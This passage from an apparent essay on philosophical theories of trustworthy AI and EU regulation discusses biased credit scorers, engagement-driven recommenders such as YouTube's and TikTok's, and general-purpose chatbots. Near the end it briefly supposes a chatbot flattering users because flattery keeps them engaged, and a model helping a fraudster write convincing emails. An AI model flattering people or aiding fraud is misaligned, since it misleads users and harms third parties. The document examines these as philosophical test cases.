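Information about how different data would have changed the result is just what Simion and Kelp's mortgage applicant needs. But the Court mainly wanted people to be able to contest automated decisions. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation, takes the same view of explanations under Article 86. An explanation that helps someone improve their score may not help them contest it. For example, an applicant might learn that she would have got the mortgage with a smaller overdraft, but not that the scorer also counted her postcode against her.

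### A scorer that is worse for a minority

Nyrup thinks that functions alone are not enough to make an AI system trustworthy, and raises the case of a credit scorer that works well overall but is biased against a minority. To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, 500 of them from a minority, and can choose between two models.

| | Majority (9,500 people) | Minority (500 people) | Everyone |
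|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% accurate, 760 errors | 60% accurate, 200 errors | 90.4% accurate, 960 errors |
| Model B | 85% accurate, 1,425 errors | 85% accurate, 75 errors | 85% accurate, 1,500 errors |

If a scorer's function is to assess loan applicants accurately, Model A has the stronger disposition to do what it ought to do. Kelp and Simion's account then implies that Model A is more trustworthy, even though it misjudges two in five minority applicants.

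Kelp and Simion's published reply to their critics does not discuss this example, but their theory has further implications for it. Trustworthiness can concern a narrower task, such as assessing minority applicants, and Model B is more trustworthy at that. The speakers' interests also help determine which tasks count, so a minority applicant could truly say that Model A is not a trustworthy scorer while the bank truly says that it is. This answer assumes that the scorer ought to assess each group accurately, not just do well on average. That is plausible if people in every group have benefited from accurate scores, but less plausible if only the lenders' profit matters, since mistakes about 5% of applicants may cost a bank very little.

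The account still gives no reason to object to unequal treatment as such, unless equal treatment is part of the scorer's function. If Model A's accuracy for the minority rose to 86%, Model A would be more accurate than Model B for both groups. Many people would then prefer Model A, but some would still want the bank to justify the remaining gap between them.

The Act's data rules do not require the bank to choose Model B either. Article 10 does not set a minimum accuracy for any group or require equal accuracy across groups. But the provider must use data that are suitably representative of the people it intends the system to assess. It must also look for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. A provider that discovered the 60% figure would have to investigate it despite the 90.4% figure, and might, for instance, need to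 collect better data about the minority.

To discover the figure, the provider may need to know who belongs to the minority, but data protection law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity and health. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do and they delete it afterwards. The European Union's amendment extends this permission to deployers, so the bank could itself check the scorer, but the permission doesn't require it to.

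Ferrario's measure of overall trustworthiness could hide the same problem, because it combines many requirements into one level. A scorer's level might stay the same while its accuracy for a minority fell, unless the measure gave that accuracy enough weight.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU's approach in the Act confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They draw up a set of variables for comparing research on trust and use it to review earlier work on institutional trust and on AI in the public sector. They conclude that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and is overselling what its regulation can achieve. It is uncertain whether the EU can bring about trust in this way, and people may trust AI systems more or less than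 the systems deserve.

Acceptable risk and trustworthiness don't always go together. A program that recommends films may do it badly and still pose an acceptable risk, because so little depends on it. A very dependable system may pose an unacceptable risk if its rare failures would be catastrophic. Kelp and Simion should agree, since they define trustworthiness by the strength of a disposition and not by how much harm a failure would do. However, high stakes might raise the threshold for calling something trustworthy.

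The Act's text gives some support to the charge that it treats acceptable risk as trustworthiness. It sorts systems by risk, and Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risks acceptable. But no article equates the two, so the charge is an interpretation of the Act's approach. The charge of overselling is easier to support, since the European Commission says that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". The review covers the public sector, however, so it is weaker evidence about whether people will trust banks that use AI.

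### Does the law entitle people to trust?

Simion and Willard-Kyle offer a possible defence of the Commission's claim. They argue that if a norm in operation requires someone to do something, other people are entitled by default to trust them to do it. For example, you can trust a driver to stop at a red light without any evidence about that driver. This is reasonable because people generally follow norms, partly out of habit and partly because others punish them if they don't, even if only with a glare.

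Simion and Willard-Kyle find some support in experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People tend to reject very unequal offers, which suggests that they will give up money to enforce a norm of fairness. But you lose the entitlement to trust if you know, or should have known, that people routinely break the norm, as pedestrians do when they cross quiet streets away from the official crossings.

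On this view, an applicant can be entitled to trust a bank to explain its decision just because the law requires it. The Act's norms apply to providers and deployers, so they entitle her to trust the provider to look for bias and the bank to explain, but they don't entitle her to trust the scorer. Other norms apply to the scorer, but Simion and Willard-Kyle's argument for trusting by default depends on habit, self-interest and the prospect of punishment, none of which affects a scorer. To be entitled to trust the scorer, the applicant would need other grounds, such as good test results.

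The norm must also be in operation. The Act's requirements for credit scorers will not take effect until December 2027, and they may never apply to exempt scorers. An applicant will rarely know whether her bank uses an exempt scorer.

The existence of a law also doesn't show that companies obey it. Simion and Willard-Kyle observe that social norms tend to disappear when people stop following them, so a norm's survival is some evidence that people comply. A law's survival is weaker evidence, because a law can remain in force while nearly everyone ignores it. People are also less willing to enforce norms when doing so is expensive. In one ultimatum experiment that Simion and Willard-Kyle cite, only one of 24 people rejected an offer when the stakes were highest. Someone who urgently needs a mortgage may likewise apply to another bank rather than spend months challenging the first one. Providers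 of credit scorers assess their own compliance, so if applicants didn't bring challenges, regulators would have to find out whether the providers had done this properly.

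## Systems that work as intended and still do harm

A biased credit scorer may do exactly what its function requires. The problem is sharper for recommender systems, the programs that choose the next video, song or post for each user, because the harm can come from how well they work. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, uses the example of YouTube's recommender, whose function is to keep people watching to bring in advertising revenue. Given a choice between a video that closely matches someone's history and one more likely to keep them watching, the system picks the second. Carter cites research from 2020 suggesting that this leads it to recommend more conspiracy videos than people's searches would explain. YouTube may have changed the system since, but the philosophical problem arises for any recommender that holds attention this way.

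### Carter's dilemma

Carter asks which functions create obligations. Some AI systems have a representational function, meaning that they are supposed to represent the world accurately. Examples include tumour detectors and FaceNet, which identifies faces in photographs. Developers train such systems for accuracy, and people keep using them because they are accurate. Other systems have practical functions. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, for example, is meant to write useful code rather than represent the world.

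If every function creates obligations, YouTube's recommender ought to keep people watching. It is maximally trustworthy if it is as strongly disposed as possible to do so, even while it spreads conspiracy theories. Carter calls this result a non-starter. If only representational functions create the relevant obligations, the recommender is no longer trustworthy, but neither are AlphaCode and most other AI systems. Carter doesn't see how Simion and Kelp could distinguish a harmless coding system from a source of conspiracy theories, since neither has the function of representing the world.

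Treating a recommender's predictions of what each person will watch as representations wouldn't help, because accurate predictions are what make it so good at holding people's attention. Kelp and Simion agree with Carter that excluding AlphaCode would be wrong, so they let practical functions count and defend the result for YouTube.

### A function that works against the user

Nyrup makes a similar objection about recommenders in general. Their designers intend them to increase engagement and sales, and they still exist partly because they succeed at this. The design function and the etiological function therefore match, so Simion and Kelp's override rule makes no difference. Yet recommenders can encourage compulsive use, exploit anger and push people towards extreme views.

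Nyrup thinks the account goes wrong because it generalises from simple tools. Knives still exist because they help their users, who are also the people who need to trust them. An AI system may instead serve someone whose interests conflict with the user's, such as a gambling company looking for vulnerable customers. Nyrup asks why users should trust a technology whose function is to exploit their trust.

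Simion and Kelp never say that the user has to benefit from a system's function, and in their reply they accept that the function of YouTube's system is to keep people watching. A defender of their account could still argue that an etiological function requires a benefit and that the benefit must go to the user. The recommender's function would then be to find videos that people are glad to have watched, and a feed that kept them up late with videos they regretted would be malfunctioning.

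Nyrup uses a comparison to challenge the idea that designers could simply add "avoid polarisation" to a recommender's functions. A cautious recommender is designed both to hold attention and to avoid polarising people, but it reduces polarisation only slightly. A reckless rival is designed only to hold attention. Because the cautious system fails at part of its job and the reckless one does everything it is meant to do, the account seems to rank the reckless system as more trustworthy. Yet any success in reducing polarisation ought to count in the cautious system's favour.

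Kelp and Simion's published reply doesn't discuss this comparison, but they could assess the two systems on polarisation alone. The cautious system has an obligation to avoid polarisation and some disposition to do so. The reckless one has no such obligation, and Kelp and Simion say that a recommender isn't trustworthy at something it has no function of doing. The cautious system would therefore be more trustworthy on this task. But their definition doesn't clearly support that step, because a system with no obligation to avoid polarisation has none to break. And the reckless system still does better at meeting all its obligations.

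Another suggestion is that people prefer recommenders that don't polarise, so avoiding polarisation helps explain why recommenders survive. Nyrup doubts there is evidence for this, since concern about polarisation is recent. Nyrup also finds the suggestion circular, because a theory of trustworthiness should tell us which systems deserve trust, and can't define them as the ones people tend to trust. A system might survive by convincing people that it is unbiased when it isn't. The charge of circularity is weaker if people can tell which systems are unbiased and use them for that reason.

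### The trustworthy gang member

Kelp and Simion reply that the recommender's trustworthiness depends on the task in question. If it is strongly disposed to keep people watching in normal conditions, it is trustworthy at that task. It isn't trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories or at doing what is morally right, because it has neither function. They consider both verdicts correct.

A critic might still object that a system that meets all its obligations must be trustworthy without qualification. Kelp and Simion reply that if we extend the account beyond single tasks, we should ask about attributive trustworthiness, or trustworthiness as a member of a kind. A gang member's readiness to carry out a killing ordered by the boss counts towards being a trustworthy gang member, although the killing is abhorrent. They say the same applies to AI. The spread of conspiracy theories gives us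 a moral reason to modify the recommender, use it cautiously or stop using it, but such moral norms govern our use of the system and don't affect how trustworthy it is.

The gang example is persuasive partly because we look at it from the side of the boss, who can trust the killer, rather than the victim, who can't. YouTube can likewise trust its recommender to hold an audience, but Nyrup is asking about the viewer. Kelp and Simion's account allows the viewer to say correctly that the system isn't trustworthy at recommending accurate videos. But she probably also thinks the system is failing to do something it ought to do, and on their account it isn't failing at anything.

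Elsewhere in the same reply, they do let morality affect trustworthiness. They imagine two law-abiding nurseries, one of which serves more fruit. They say that nursery is more trustworthy because nurseries are subject to moral and social norms as well as laws, and those norms favour healthy meals. For AI, though, they count only function-based obligations. The difference makes sense if only people and their institutions can have moral duties. But it oddly implies that if robots replaced the nursery's staff, serving more fruit would no longer make the robots more trustworthy, unless feeding children well were part of their function.

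In 2023, Simion and Kelp counted it as a strength of their account that it explains why trustworthy AI often has properties such as safety and justice. The later reply doesn't contradict this, given their proviso about proper functioning, but it shows that the explanation can apply "often" only if justice helps explain why many types of AI still exist. Simion and Kelp give no evidence that it does, and recommenders and credit scorers look like counterexamples. The reasons for demanding justice from these systems are moral norms that, according to the reply, have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

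Nyrup suspects that designers and policymakers often use "trustworthy" in a moral sense. They want people to trust AI when, and only when, doing so would be morally good. Kelp and Simion can reply that this confuses two questions, whether a system does its job and whether anyone should give it that job. Separating the questions is useful, but it means that a system may be trustworthy even if nobody should use it.

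### Obligations from social roles

Nyrup would derive a machine's obligations from social practices, not from its functions. An AI system takes part in a practice, such as medical diagnosis, if it does the job of a human participant or contributes to what the participants do. Its obligations come from the norms that should govern its role, given how its arrival changes the practice. Roughly, these are the norms that would best allow the practice to serve its overall social function.

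Diagnosis, for example, guides treatment, but it also helps patients understand their condition, consent to treatment and plan their lives. If doctors understand the case well enough to explain it, the diagnostic system doesn't have to. But if they rely on the system so much that they lose this understanding, it acquires an obligation to explain. A program could therefore become less trustworthy without changing, because its users had grown dependent on it. A hospital deciding whether to keep the program has to consider both the doctors and the program, even though some people will think only the doctors are at fault.

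Kelp and Simion doubt that this helps with YouTube. They think the social function of its recommender is to recommend watchable content, which it may do perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. Nyrup acknowledges that some practices serve unjust ends, and tentatively suggests defining social practices as ones that benefit everyone or let people hold each other to account. Kelp and Simion object that the activity around YouTube's recommender might then not be a social practice, and so would give the recommender no obligations. They also consider applying moral norms to any machine with a human-like role in a practice, but this seems to them far too broad, because it would include the factory machines that replaced manual workers.

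The objection about YouTube depends on how we describe the practice of recommending videos. When a librarian recommends a book, we expect some concern for the reader. If recommending videos is a similar practice, a system can hold people's attention perfectly and still recommend badly. It also isn't absurd to say that a robot welder in a factory ought to avoid hitting the people beside it, as a human welder should. Nyrup's harder problem is to say which norms should govern a practice without assuming the moral conclusions the theory was meant to support.

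### What EU law requires of recommenders

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned harmful manipulation. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The distortion must also impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate.

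A recommender could therefore break the law while doing just what its designers wanted. But most recommenders probably don't fall under the ban. Ranking videos by how long people are likely to watch them is not obviously a subliminal or deceptive technique, and an investigator would also have to connect the technique with a distorted decision and serious harm.

The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include recommender systems as a category either, though it does include some uses of them, such as placing targeted job adverts. It also includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but not a video feed that sways voters as a side effect of holding their attention.

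The EU deals with most of the problem through another law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). As Verfassungsblog (2023) summarises it, online platforms must tell users how their recommenders work, and very large ones must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. These largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including any that come from the design of their recommenders. The risks include harm to elections, public health, children and mental well-being. A platform may therefore have to act on conspiracy videos even if they are legal.

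The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November 2026 describes a "rabbit hole" effect in TikTok's "For You" feed, in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more the feed recommends similar ones (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, 2026). This can harm users if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that repetition may do harm even if each video complies with TikTok's rules. The feed need not be malfunctioning, since it is supposed to learn what people watch and show them more of it.

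TikTok already uses "dispersion models" to break up runs of similar videos that could be harmful in quantity. Its feed is therefore rather like Nyrup's cautious recommender, which has an extra function that it may perform poorly. Isola finds that TikTok doesn't state in its risk report how much repetition the models allow. TikTok supports its "Medium" rating of the remaining risk by citing its removal of videos that break its rules, but dispersion is for videos that don't break them. The Digital Services Act requires the measures to be effective, so a company can't comply just by giving its system a good purpose.

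The Commission had already found in February that TikTok's addictive design appeared to break the same law, though neither set of findings is final. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* suggests changes such as disabling infinite scroll over time and adapting the recommender. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, TikTok called the findings against it "categorically false", and its parent company could face a fine of up to 6% of global turnover.

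The preamble to the 2026 amendment to the AI Act also makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for examining AI in very large platforms, although the Commission's AI Office can still enforce the AI Act afterwards. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would let people switch off addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

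All these duties fall on companies, which fits Kelp and Simion's view that moral norms govern our use of a recommender. But this doesn't show that they are right about the recommender itself, because Nyrup could support the same laws and still call the feed untrustworthy.

### Chatbots and models without a single purpose

Another of Carter's examples is ChatGPT as it was in early 2023. Carter says it was optimised for fluent conversation, even if that made it less accurate, and so lacked a representational function. People now use chatbots to write software, do research, translate and study, so fluency alone can't explain why chatbots still exist.

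If a general-purpose model has one broad function, to do whatever its users ask, then a model that helps a fraudster write convincing emails is meeting its obligation. Developers can add a design norm by training it to refuse, but under Simion and Kelp's override rule, the etiological norm of doing as users ask would take precedence. The account avoids this result only if refusing such requests has also helped keep these models in use.

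A general-purpose model seems better described as having many functions. It could then be trustworthy at writing code and untrustworthy at giving legal advice, which suits an account that starts from particular tasks. A new use is harder to assess because it has no history. The model therefore has an obligation to do it well only if its designers intended that use, and they may not have had anything so specific in mind.

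Whether chatbots ought to be accurate also depends on why people keep using them. Simion and Kelp say that the practice of telling each other things survives because it gives people knowledge, so people who assert things without knowledge are asserting badly. If people keep using chatbots for the same reason, chatbots have a function-based obligation to be accurate. But if people keep using them partly because they enjoy flattery, flattering people may be one of chatbots' functions, and Carter's problem arises again. Nyrup could derive the obligation more directly by saying that a chatbot takes part in the practice of telling when it answers questions.

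The AI Act can't rely on intended purpose alone for general-purpose models, so it regulates them separately from the systems that companies build with them. It defines these models by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. Since August 2025 their providers have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A company that builds a credit scorer on a general-purpose model still has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

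The European Union's 2026 amendment goes further for one kind of harm. From December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to generate such material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. The provider of a general-purpose image generator can therefore break the ban even if it intended the system for something else.
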